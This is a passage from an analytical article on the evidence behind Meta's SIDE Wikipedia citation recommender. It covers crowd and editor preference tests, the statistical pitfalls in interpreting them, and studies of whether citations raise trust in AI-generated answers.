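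The wording of the question may have favoured the original citations, because a worker deciding whether an article is "appropriate" might consider the newspaper's reputation, while "better supports" refers only to the content. SIDE was also a stronger system, as its neural networks could recognise a fact stated in different words. Nobody has tested both systems on the same claims, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better technology. The selection of claims still seems the most likely main cause, because how often workers chose the suggestion varied with the quality of the original within each study as well as between them.

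### Later studies and what they add

No published study appears to have repeated SIDE's crowd comparison with a current model. The closest is *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to find the missing reference in 130 excerpts from computer science papers. Graduate students then judged whether the suggested papers could replace the original, meaning they offered equal or stronger evidence for the claim. The students could approve any number of papers, including none.

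With Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, the system's first suggestion was the original paper 59.7% of the time and a paper the students had approved 71.6% of the time. When it could make five suggestions, the students had approved at least one in 87.8% of cases. But Choi and colleagues were among the annotators, and nobody had to say whether a suggestion was better than the original.

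One of their examples also suggests a fairly loose idea of what counts as a replacement. The excerpt lists image collections used in an experiment. For one of them, Oxford Pets, it cites "Cats and dogs", the 2012 paper that introduced the collection. The system suggested "The truth about cats and dogs", a related paper from 2011. A reader who wanted to know what was in the collection would need the 2012 paper.

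People approve of a suggested citation much more readily than they prefer it to the original. For *WikiRef* (2018), annotators looked at five suggested references for each of 25 Wikipedia articles on computer science and found 63% of the suggestions relevant, but they had no originals to compare them with. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators chose the four most important references in a research article and then saw a model's choices. About 78% of the time, they said they would include at least one of the model's references in a revised list, and about 21% of the time they said they had overlooked something important. But they considered the model's top choice worth including only about 32% of the time. Because the annotators knew which references came from the model, the researchers measured its accuracy using only the lists annotators had made before seeing its choices.

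Using language models as judges would be a cheap way to repeat SIDE's study, but their preferences about citations don't match people's very well. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. The best of 11 models made the same choice 62.7% of the time and GPT-5 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people.

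In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), judges compared whole answers to scientific questions, with 12,249 pairs in the larger of two datasets. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in source variety between two answers made people 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer with more varied sources, but it made the four language models 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to do so. Only the people could open the sources. A model that judged citations by their appearance in this way would be a poor substitute for SIDE's crowd workers, who at least read a passage from each source.

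Writing style can also influence crowd workers. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), they preferred a language model's rewrites of biased Wikipedia sentences to the edits made by Wikipedia's editors. The models usually changed what the editor had changed, but they also changed much more. In one case, the editor had only deleted the word "unfortunately", while the models made many other changes. The researchers suspected that these extra improvements to grammar and style had influenced the workers. A review in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, also noted that the models' changes were sometimes too broad. In SIDE's study, workers could similarly have been drawn to a clearly written passage that repeated the claim's words, whether or not an editor would accept the website it came from.

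## What Wikipedia editors chose

Petroni and colleagues also showed SIDE's suggestions to people with Wikipedia accounts, through a public demo. These users chose SIDE's source more often than the original, but most often they said they would use neither. The test was small, and the preprint's figures for it are inconsistent.

### How the demo worked

The demo showed a claim with its original citation and SIDE's top suggestion, without revealing which was which. Users said which one they would use to verify the claim, or that they would use neither. They could read the full text of both sources, whereas the crowd workers had seen only one passage from each and apparently had to choose one. All the original citations had verification scores below 0, which meant they were weak by SIDE's measure.

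By the time of the preprint, 43 logged-in users had made 106 judgments, not counting the researchers' own. These covered only about 59 claims, at an average of 1.8 judgments per claim. Logging in requires only an account, and the preprint doesn't report how much these users had edited. They presumably chose to take part, so they may have been more interested in such tools than most editors.

Users chose the original citation in 16% of cases and SIDE's suggestion in 26%. The preprint gives a combined figure of 65% for the suggestion and "neither", which leaves 39% for "neither". These shares add up to 81%, and the preprint doesn't explain the other 19%. Perhaps some users skipped a claim or said they were unsure.

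The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023. Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants*, which covered the journal version, gives different figures for the AI-suggested and original citations, and these figures leave even more unexplained.

| Answer | 2022 preprint | Press report on the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| SIDE's suggestion | 26% | 21% |
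| Original citation | 16% | 10% |
| Neither | 39% (by subtraction) | 39% (described as no preference) |
| Not explained | 19% | 30% |

### What "neither" means for an editor

According to Scientific American, 39% of the users "did not have a preference". Aleksandra Urman, a computational communication scientist at the University of Zurich quoted in the article, pointed out that users were twice as likely to prefer neither source as to prefer SIDE's, and that they would then still have to search for a citation online. Most readers, however, would take "did not have a preference" to mean that the users considered the two sources about equally good.

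The preprint supports Urman's reading, because "none of the two" was a possible answer and 39% is the share left over for it. An editor who finds both sources equally good can keep the existing citation, but one who finds neither good enough still has to find a third source, or else rewrite or delete the claim.

An example Meta used to promote SIDE shows how an editor might reject both citations. Meta's *How AI could help make Wikipedia entries more accurate* (2022) describes a Wikipedia article that said the Los Angeles Philharmonic had appointed Simon Woods as its next president and chief executive officer, starting on 22 January 2018. The original citation led to a press release about the new head of a Dallas orchestra, who was starting on the same day. SIDE suggested a Violinist.com blog post that had the right orchestra, person and date. However, it called the job "Chief Executive Director"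 and, in the sentence Meta quotes, didn't mention the title of president. The blog post is clearly the better source, and a crowd worker would probably have picked it, but an editor might still want the orchestra's own announcement or a newspaper report.

Petroni and colleagues treat the "neither" answers as partly a success. They divide an editor's work into two steps, checking whether the existing source supports the claim and, if it doesn't, searching for another. A user who rejects both sources gets no help from SIDE with the second step but confirms that it was right to flag the original. They therefore take the combined 65% as evidence that SIDE can find citations that fail verification. Meta argues that flagging is useful on its own because editors can go straight to the doubtful citations without reading thousands of sound ones.

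Urman doesn't dispute this. She told Scientific American that SIDE could be useful for flagging citations that may not fit, although she thought the real question was what the Wikipedia community would find most useful. Her criticism is mainly of the citations SIDE suggests.

The 65% probably overstates how many of the flagged originals were bad. Someone who chose SIDE's suggestion may have thought the original adequate but slightly worse. Only the 39% who chose "neither" clearly rejected the original, and some of them may have objected to the publisher even though the source supported the claim. The demo also included no citations that SIDE considered sound, so it can't show how much more often users reject flagged citations than sound ones. The separate test on citations that editors had tagged "failed verification" is better evidence that SIDE's lowest scores pick out bad citations.

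Even a suggestion that usually fails can save time if it is quick to check. Suppose an editor reads the original citation first and looks at SIDE's suggestion only after rejecting it. If everyone who chose the suggestion would also have rejected the original, the suggestion would be good enough in 26 of every 65 such cases, or 40%. Checking it would then save time on average if a search from scratch takes more than 2.5 times as long as the check. With the later figures (21 of 60, or 35%), a search would have to take nearly three times as long. That seems likely for many claims, because SIDE points to a particular passage and an editor can dismiss an irrelevant one in seconds. But a plausible source that lacks one detail takes much longer to rule out.

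### Whether the lead over the original could be chance

With so few judgments, SIDE's lead over the original might be luck. The researchers checked this with a sign test, which ignores the "neither" answers and counts only judgments with a winner. If users had no real preference between the two sources, each of these judgments would be like a coin toss. The probability that SIDE would win at least w of n judgments is then

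P = [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgments out of n.

The preprint gives a P value of 0.0178 and a two-tailed value of 0.0357. The two-tailed value is fairer because the original could have won, and it includes the chance of an equally large lead in that direction. Both values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

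A split of 30 to 15 produces exactly these P values, but 26% and 16% of 106 judgments are 28 and 17. With that split, the one-tailed P is 0.068 and the two-tailed P is 0.135, so the result is no longer significant.

The preprint doesn't resolve the discrepancy. According to its abstract, SIDE's suggestions collected "over 60% more preferences" than the originals, which fits 28 to 17 but not 30 to 15, which is twice as many. The later shares of 21% and 10% are also close to two to one, so the P value may come from a different count of the votes than the percentages printed beside it, though this is only a guess.

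Both calculations also assume that the judgments were independent, which they weren't. Many claims had more than one judgment, and the average user made two or three. If SIDE found an excellent source for one claim, everyone who saw that claim would tend to choose it, so three votes would be little more evidence than one. If people judging the same claim always agreed, 45 votes at 1.8 per claim would amount to only 25 separate results, and a split of 30 to 15 would shrink to about 17 to 8, with a P value of 0.054, or 0.108 two-tailed. The lack of independence probably matters less than that, given how often the crowd workers disagreed about the same claim, but the preprint doesn't report how often the demo's users agreed.

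The researchers were also still collecting judgments and planned to update the figures. Repeating a test as the data come in raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck. The preprint doesn't mention a planned stopping point or a correction for this.

So the demo is weak evidence that editors prefer SIDE's suggestions to the citations it flags, though the preference is plausible because crowd workers leaned the same way in a much larger test. The demo is much firmer evidence that users usually would not choose SIDE's top suggestion, even when the original citation was poor. If the 106 judgments had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for SIDE's 26% would run from about 19% to 36%, well below half.

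### How Wikipedians received SIDE

Meta's researchers registered the project in January 2022 on Meta-Wiki, a site where Wikimedia volunteers coordinate their work. The site has no connection with Meta. Most of the publicity came that July, when Meta announced SIDE. TechCrunch reported that Wikipedia was using the technology in "a production phase (not live entries)", which made SIDE sound like a joint project.

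The Wikimedia Foundation did not collaborate on SIDE. A member of its partnerships team said so in a Facebook group for Wikipedians, adding that she had got Facebook to correct its documentation (The Signpost, *In the media*, 2022). Meta's announcement also includes a note that Wikimedia is not a partner and that SIDE is not automatically updating anything on Wikipedia. However, Petroni and colleagues thank two of the Foundation's researchers for their support throughout the project, including Miriam Redi, who led the study of why sentences need citations.

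The Signpost was more concerned about consultation. Wikimedia projects normally discuss new features with volunteers and seek their consent during development. The newspaper couldn't find any such discussions of Meta's projects and asked readers to point out any it had missed. Its report doesn't assess the quality of SIDE's suggestions.

Some experienced Wikimedians liked the idea. Shani Evenstein Sigalov, a researcher at Tel Aviv University and a long-time contributor, called SIDE "a powerful example" of how machine learning can help volunteers get more done. Her comment appeared in Meta's own announcement, so it is weak evidence of what editors in general think. The demo's 43 users are the closest thing to a sample of editors, but the preprint reports only which sources they chose, not what they thought of the tool.

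Later accounts have sometimes made the editors' verdict sound more favourable to SIDE than it was. The 70% preference for SIDE's suggestions came from the crowd workers, but the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025), a post from its Wikimedia residency, attributes it to "human editors". The post also repeats Urman's point about users who wanted neither source, and adds that SIDE's practical usefulness "remains to be seen".

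### What became of the demo

Meta hoped eventually to build a platform where editors could find citation problems and quickly fix the citation or the article. The lead researcher, Fabio Petroni, left the company's AI lab in September 2022, two months after the announcement, and co-founded the start-up Samaya AI. His slides for a 2023 workshop, *Can machines assist humans in discovering new knowledge?*, still gave the demo's address. It is unclear how long the demo stayed online after that.

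The slides also show that the researchers reused SIDE's search pipeline for PEER, a language model that proposes edits. They trained PEER on about seven million edits from Wikipedia's history and used the pipeline to find documents relevant to each edit.

A programmer with the username geohci reused the flagging part of SIDE separately. *side*, the programmer's modified copy of Meta's published code, keeps the verification engine but removes the code for building the web index and training the models. It fetches a claim from a live Wikipedia article and the text of its cited source, then scores the pair. The programmer intended to host it on Toolforge, a Wikimedia service for volunteers' tools. The stated aim was to check existing citations without searching for replacements.

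More recent projects have also chosen to check only claims that already have citations. The exploration of automated checks on Wikimedia Phabricator leaves out uncited claims because they would require an extra step to find sources. The researcher's software could retrieve the sources for only about three-quarters of 251 recently added citations with a web address, and websites blocked most of the other requests. The Foundation's staff had not decided whether to show the results to newcomers as they add a citation or to experienced editors who review other people's changes.

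*AI Source Verification*, by Alaexis, describes a volunteer's tool that only flags citations. Editors install a script, and when they click on a citation, a language model judges whether the source supports the claim. The tool catches about 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good citations, but only one in 20 to 50 of the references its author checked had a real problem. If one in 20 fail, a check of 1,000 citations would correctly flag 35 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flag up to about 140 of the 950 good ones, so as few as one in five warnings would be right. Editors who followed the warnings would still find bad citations about four times as often as by checking at random, so Meta's argument for flagging holds up even for a tool whose warnings are usually wrong.

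Few editors seem to use the tool so far. In early 2026, Alaexis reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the tool's server received about 20 to 30 requests a day, but wasn't sure all of them were real.

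## How a preference becomes a number, and what the number leaves out

Crowd workers preferred SIDE's suggestions 70% of the time and users of its demo chose them 26% of the time, although both figures cover roughly the tenth of citations that SIDE rated weakest. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. The 70% is the share of claims for which most of five workers preferred SIDE's suggestion, when they apparently had to pick a source, while the 26% is a share of individual answers from people who could reject both sources.

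### What to divide by

Suppose that s judgments favour only the suggestion, o favour only the original, b accept both and n reject both. The suggestion's result could be any of these:

- its share of decisive choices, s / (s + o)
- its share of all judgments, s / (s + o + b + n)
- how often people find it suitable, (s + b) / (s + o + b + n)

In the main test by Fetahu and colleagues, workers preferred the suggested citation 2,287 times and the original 3,768 times, found both suitable 4,506 times, and found neither suitable 1,242 times. They therefore preferred the suggestion in 37.8% of decisive choices and 19.4% of all judgments, but found it suitable in 57.6% of pairs, against 70.1% for the original. The decisive choices, which favour the original, are most relevant to an editor deciding whether to replace it. The 57.6% is more relevant to an editor who plans to keep the original and add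 a second source.

The denominator matters just as much for SIDE's demo. Users chose the suggested citation in 26% of all answers and the original in 16%, so the suggestion got 62% of the answers that picked one of the two. In the later figures in Scientific American, the suggestion has a lower share of all answers but a higher share of those that picked a citation.

| | News citations (Fetahu and colleagues) | SIDE's demo, 2022 preprint | SIDE's demo, 2023 press report |
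|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion's share of all judgments | 19.4% | 26% | 21% |
| Suggestion's share of decisive choices | 37.8% | 62% | 68% |
| Suggestion's votes compared with the original's | 39% fewer | 62.5% more | 110% more |

The last row shows the meaning of "over 60% more preferences" in the preprint's abstract, which is easy to misread as "over 60% of preferences". The two percentages are nearly equal at this split but far apart at most others. For example, a source that wins 70% of decisive choices has 133% more votes than its rival, and one that wins 55% has 22% more.

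Leaving out undecided answers makes a preference look stronger. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties when analysing comparisons of AI models but treats the result as a best case, since ties are most common in contests that are already close. Lee also gives a rule of thumb for how many decisive judgments a study needs:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the true preference share and 50%. With that many judgments, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

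For a share of 62%, δ is 0.12 and n is about 183 decisive answers. Only 42% of the demo's answers were decisive, so it needed about 435 answers in total, but it had 106. With about 45 decisive answers, it could reliably detect only a preference of about 74% or more. The crowd study had 2,016 decisions, far more than the 263 needed to detect a 60% share.

A tie also doesn't always mean that two options are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) looks at sites where people compare answers from two chatbots and 30% to 40% of votes are draws. It finds that draws are more common for very easy and highly objective questions. The same is probably true of citations. If a claim gives the date of an election, any two decent newspapers will confirm it, and a vote for "both" mostly reflects how easy the claim is to source.

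### How much the judges agreed

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer, counting only pairs who saw the same claim. If five workers split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. A three-to-two split gives 40%. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all votes. If 60% of votes go to the suggestion and 40% to the original, two random votes match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

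The kappa of 0.2 for SIDE's crowd workers therefore corresponds to an observed agreement of 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.48, or about 62%. Fetahu and colleagues' workers agreed 64% of the time, but they had more answers to choose from. If their individual votes were distributed like the final results, they would have matched by chance only about 30% of the time, which gives a kappa of nearly 0.5.

SIDE's agreement score of 0.2 is low even for crowdworkers. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2021), workers judged how relevant web pages were to a search query. Kappa was 0.498 when they had to pick the more relevant of two pages, 0.253 when they could also call the two equivalent, and 0.170 when they graded pages one at a time. However, the researchers had drawn the pages evenly from three levels of relevance, so many of the choices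 must have been easy, and they removed workers who got too many test questions wrong. SIDE's workers often had to choose between two pages on the same subject, which is harder.

Low agreement makes the verdict on any single claim unreliable, but it doesn't invalidate the overall preference. Random clicking pulls a preference share towards 50%, so if some of SIDE's workers clicked at random, the rest preferred its suggestions by more than the published figures indicate.

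### What majority voting adds

A majority vote exaggerates a small preference. If each of five independent workers picks the suggestion with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If five workers voted independently, each with a 60% chance of choosing the AI-suggested citation, it would win a majority on 68% of claims. If all five always agreed, the same 60% share of the votes would win it only 60% of claims.

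SIDE's workers were between these extremes. Petroni and colleagues report only majority results, but we can roughly estimate the individual votes from kappa. If the suggestion's appeal varied smoothly from claim to claim (in a beta distribution, a standard assumption), then at a kappa of 0.2, winning 60% of claims would have taken about 57% of the votes, and winning 70% would have taken about 65%. About four in ten claims would have been decided by three votes to two.

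This brings the results of the two tests of SIDE much closer together. For the tenth of citations that SIDE rated weakest, the suggestion got an estimated 65% of crowd workers' votes and 62% of the demo's decisive answers. The demo's figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 75% even if every answer was independent. Still, there is little sign that Wikipedia users and crowd workers disagreed about which source was better, though the demo's users could also say that the better one wasn't good enough.

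An editor normally decides alone, so the share of individual votes is the better guide to what one editor would choose. A majority vote helps find the right answer only if each worker is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. SIDE's workers all saw the same passages. If the passage from a good original citation omitted the key fact, perhaps only 40% of workers would still choose that citation. A majority of five would then choose it only 32% of the time, and a majority of a larger group would choose it even less often.

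### Why a result for the weakest citations doesn't apply to the rest

When a noisy measurement picks out extreme cases, a second measurement of the same cases tends to be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any test that uses a score to select weak citations.

Suppose 900 original citations all deserve a support score of 5 out of 10. A scoring system scores a third of them correctly, a third 3 points too low, and a third 3 points too high. It then flags the 300 it scored 2. They look bad, but a second system with independent errors would score them 5 on average.

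The system then scores five possible replacements for each flagged claim's citation. Each candidate is also worth 5 points, and its score is subject to the same pattern of errors. The chance that at least one candidate scores 8 is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. On average, the top candidate scores 7.6 and appears to improve the citation by 5.6 points, but the real improvement is zero.

The inflation of the winning candidate's score is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer’s curse* that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. The effect grows with the number of options. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 200, the number of passages that SIDE's searches return for each claim, it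 would be too high by about 2.7. SIDE's real candidates differ in quality and its errors are probably related, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the bias. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best option in an experiment, adds that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

SIDE used its verification score to identify the weak originals, choose the suggestions and select the passages that workers saw, so the workers' votes partly repeated SIDE's measurement, with some of the same errors. None of this would matter much if workers had judged the sources independently of the score. In the example, workers who read both sources in full would find them equally good and split evenly, so an actual preference of 60% or 70% would be evidence that the suggestions were better. The demo avoided much of this problem by giving users the full text.

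*Regressive research*, a paper about experiments on unconscious thought, describes the extreme case. Researchers sometimes use a test to select participants who were unaware of a stimulus, then check whether the stimulus influenced them anyway. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would include many people who were aware, and their performance would look like evidence of unconscious influence. SIDE's score is much better than a coin toss, but a group of original citations with low scores will still include some good ones.

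The 70% preference for suggestions in the weakest tenth therefore can't be extended to other citations. Among the 2,016 claims that workers saw, they preferred the suggestion only about 57% to 59% of the time outside that tenth, depending on whether the tenth is of those claims or of the whole test set. Workers never saw the 2,552 claims for which SIDE would have kept the original. They would have had to prefer SIDE's best alternative for 42% of those claims for suggestions to match the originals overall, which seems unlikely if SIDE's scores are any good.

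A better test would include a random sample of citations that SIDE hadn't flagged. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they enrol people with unusually high blood pressure, whose later readings tend to be lower even without treatment. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, the drop can easily be mistaken for an effect of the programme. The test could also use one system to flag the original citations and another to choose the passages, so that a mistake by the first would not automatically mislead the judges.

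### The comparison with a fresh human search

SIDE's study and Fetahu and colleagues' both compare a machine's new suggestion with the source already in the article, not with what a person would find in a new search. An editor may have added that source ten years earlier, for a different version of the sentence, and the page may have changed since. The machine searches for support for the current wording. If people prefer its suggestion, that may be because the machine searches better than people do, or only because a new search, by anyone, can improve on an old source.

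To separate these explanations, researchers would need to include new sources that editors found under the same time limit. For each of several hundred weakly cited claims, they could give one editor ten minutes to find a better source with an ordinary search engine, and a second editor ten minutes starting from the machine's suggestion. Judges would then read the original source, the machine's top suggestion and the two editors' choices in full, without knowing how each was chosen, and could accept all, some or none of them.

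If the first editor's source beat the original as often as the machine's suggestion did, most of the benefit would come from searching again. The machine could still be worth using, because it takes little effort and few volunteers want to recheck old footnotes. If the editor's source won far more often, accepting the machine's suggestion would mean using a worse citation than an editor could find in ten minutes. The second editor's results would show whether the suggestion saves time or just stops people from looking further.

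By Lee's rule, such a study would need about 1,050 decisive judgments to detect a 55% preference for one search method over the other, and roughly twice as many judgments in total if half the answers were ties. The researchers would also have to compare the machine's source directly with the editor's, because two sources that each tie with the original may not tie with each other. In Hui and Berberich's experiment, among sets of three pages with at least two ties, the three judgments were consistent with one another only 32% of the time. When workers had to choose a winner each time, the figure was 96%.

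### What a judge can tell from a passage

A passage can show whether a source supports a claim, but it usually can't show whether the source is reliable, and it almost never shows whether the claim is true.

In the imaginary lighthouse example, a worker who sees only a passage from each source should choose the anonymous blog, which gives the exact year, over the university press book. An editor who knows where the passages come from might keep the book and change the claim to match it. The worker would also choose the newspaper with the misprint over a source with the correct date, so a machine that is good at finding sources that repeat a claim's error could do very well on this kind of test.

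A broader question lets people consider a source's reliability, but it makes their answers harder to interpret. Fetahu and colleagues asked workers for a single answer on whether an article was "appropriate", so a rejection could mean that the fact was missing, that the article mentioned it only in passing, or that the worker disliked the newspaper.

*Assessing top-k preferences* (2020), a paper on evaluating search engines, describes this flexibility as an advantage. A person comparing two equally relevant news stories can still choose the more recent one, or the shorter, more focused one. This makes sense for a search engine, but in an encyclopaedia a short, readable article may be no better as a citation than a long one that contains the same fact.

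Researchers could ask about support and reliability separately, but they would need clearer instructions or better-trained judges, because SIDE's crowd workers agreed even less on how much evidence a source contained than on which source was better.

### Why pairwise tests are still useful

Despite these problems, showing people two sources and asking which is better is a reasonable and quick way to test a citation tool. Hui and Berberich's workers took 1.8 seconds to choose between two pages after reading them, compared with 2.6 seconds to grade one page. Including reading time, comparing two pages took 34 seconds and grading one took 24, so comparison took less time per page. Pairwise tests in search evaluation can require many judgments because every result may need comparing with every other, but a claim with one original citation and one suggestion needs only one comparison.

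The test can also be blind, so that judges can't favour or penalise a source for coming from a machine. It is close to the decision an editor faces with a tool like SIDE, which is whether to replace the current source with the proposed one. An editor has other options, but adding "both" and "neither" to the possible answers covers many of them with almost no extra work.

Pairwise choices may also be more stable over time than judgments of whether something is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. They looked only at models that hadn't changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often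 in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

People who judge citations may have become pickier in the same way, now that they are used to AI systems that search the web and quote their sources. In SIDE's demo, 39% of answers rejected both sources. That share could well be higher today for the same sources, while the preference for SIDE's suggestion over the original might be much the same. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had shifted over the same period. Anyone repeating SIDE's demo could do something similar by including some of the citation pairs from 2022.

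## Whether citations raise trust even when they do not support the claim

People in the tests of SIDE judged sources, whereas readers of an encyclopaedia mostly judge the text and see its sources only as small numbers after the sentences. Several studies have measured how such numbers affect people's opinion of a text, but they used answers from AI systems rather than encyclopaedia articles.

Some of these findings probably carry over to Wikipedia. An AI answer with a numbered citation looks much like a sentence in a Wikipedia article, and in both cases the reader has to open the source to learn whether it supports the claim. If people trust an answer just as much when its citation is irrelevant, most readers could miss a bad suggested citation in an article. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over, because the experiments mainly compare answers with and without citations,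 whereas replacing a source leaves the number of citations unchanged. Wikipedia's readers also expect citations, and many know that volunteers write the articles.

### An experiment with random citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and asked each of them to type in ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each group saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

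The researchers' software put each of GPT-4's finished answers into Google and cited the top results, which were not GPT-4's own sources. Like SIDE, it looked for sources for text that already existed. The paper doesn't mention any check that these pages supported the answers, so they were relevant at best. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the website showed random links from other participants' questions instead.

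People rated answers without citations 7.73 on average, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations is small enough that it could be due to chance. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the groups, the citations probably caused the increase of about 0.4 points. People also rated answers to factual questions higher than answers to other questions, by a similar amount.

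The analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them and some people are more trusting than others. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error would nearly double. An increase of 0.4 points would still be statistically significant, but much smaller differences would not.

According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The evidence is indirect. In the main regression, having citations added 0.394 points and having random ones subtracted 0.268, so trust was 0.126 points higher with random citations than with none. Ding and colleagues don't report a test of whether that difference is distinguishable from zero. With so few people in the two groups, its margin of error would be at least 0.2 points, and about 0.4 with the correlation assumed above.

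The 0.126 may also be wrong. The two coefficients imply an average gain of about 0.28 points across relevant and random citations, but the raw averages show a gain of 0.41. The regression's "random" group may also include some people who saw no citations, in which case the gain from random citations over none would be closer to 0.2. Both 0.126 and 0.2 are within the larger margin of error.

Ding and colleagues' one direct test covered only random citations that people had checked by moving the mouse over the number, which displayed the web address. Answers with these citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The test therefore gave no sign that a random citation raised trust once people had seen where it led. But the comparison wasn't randomised, because people chose which citations to check and may have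 picked answers they already doubted.

It is also unclear why random citations did worse than relevant ones, since most people had no way of knowing they were random. People checked citations on only about one answer in ten. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have had to lose nearly 3 points, but the checked answers with random citations were only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. The researchers also found no loss of trust in later answers after someone had checked a random citation. Some of the apparent penalty may therefore be chance.

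### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. They preregistered it, recording the design and planned analysis in advance. They recruited people to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults.

Participants read answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search summaries, and everyone saw the same text. One group of 785 people also saw clickable links to sources, another group of 814 saw no links, and the remaining groups saw other designs. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average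 of these five ratings, with bias reversed.

Links raised trust by 0.091 points, the same as if one person in eleven had rated everything a full point higher and everyone else's ratings had stayed the same. The regression gave a p-value below 0.001, but it too treated each person's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also reshuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance would produce such a large difference. This method avoids the problem and gave p = 0.030, so the effect is probably real, but small.

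For each person, the researchers randomly chose three of seven answers and replaced one link in each with a bad one. The replacement was broken in five of the seven answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Answers with a bad link scored 0.021 points lower than the same answers with good links, a difference that was not statistically significant. That would leave them roughly 0.08 points above answers with no links. This result is the main basis for Li and Aral's conclusion that links raise trust even when they are wrong or invented.

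The test doesn't fully support the conclusion. The researchers never made every link in an answer bad, and people can easily miss one bad link among several good ones. The results are also compatible with a loss of 0.05 points, more than half of what links added. The irrelevant links, which most resemble a citation that fails verification, appeared in only two answers. Their estimated effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.13 points, so the experiment can't show whether an irrelevant link cancels the whole benefit of having links.

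Google's own mistakes provided a more realistic case. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, its system included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending, and cited an article about deflation. Li and Aral had no valid version of this answer, so they left it out when comparing good links with bad ones but kept it when comparing links with no links. Links significantly raised people's trust in this answer. They had no significant effect on trust in the answer about vaccines, which also misstated what its source recommended. Links made a significant difference on only three of the nine topics, so neither result deserves much weight by itself.

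People did respond to warnings they could see without clicking. Another group saw coloured highlighting, with orange for statements that Google's search had contradicted or failed to confirm. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, and answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than answers that also had some reassuring green. Wikipedia's "failed verification" tag is a similar visible warning, whereas an ordinary citation number looks the same whether or not its source supports the claim.

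Li and Aral told participants at the start that some of the information might be fictitious, which may have made them warier than usual. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people outside the technology industry. The effect did not differ significantly with how often people used AI, although almost a third of the sample had never used an AI search engine. The effect may therefore have survived the spread of AI search since 2024, but its size may have changed.

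### How researchers measure what wins votes

Larger studies have measured preference instead of trust. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models that can search the web, and vote for the better one. They then checked whether the winning answers tended to have more citations. They had to account for model quality, since better models might also cite more.

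The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of pairwise contests into rankings. It gives each AI model a strength β and sets the probability that A's answer beats B's at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

If both have the same strength, the probability is 50%. To study a feature of the answers, such as the number of citations, researchers add a term for it:

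P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

Here z is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, usually in standard deviations, and γ is the feature's coefficient. A computer finds the strengths and coefficients that make the recorded votes most likely. If γ is 0.29 and two AI models are equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.29), or 57%, of the votes that pick a winner. If γ is zero, the feature has no association with winning, and if γ is negative, answers with more of the feature tend to lose.

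The coefficient is still only a correlation, because nobody assigns the citations at random and the formula controls only for the variables researchers include. Long answers usually contain more citations, so if people liked long answers and never looked at citations, citations would still have a positive coefficient unless the formula had a separate term for length.

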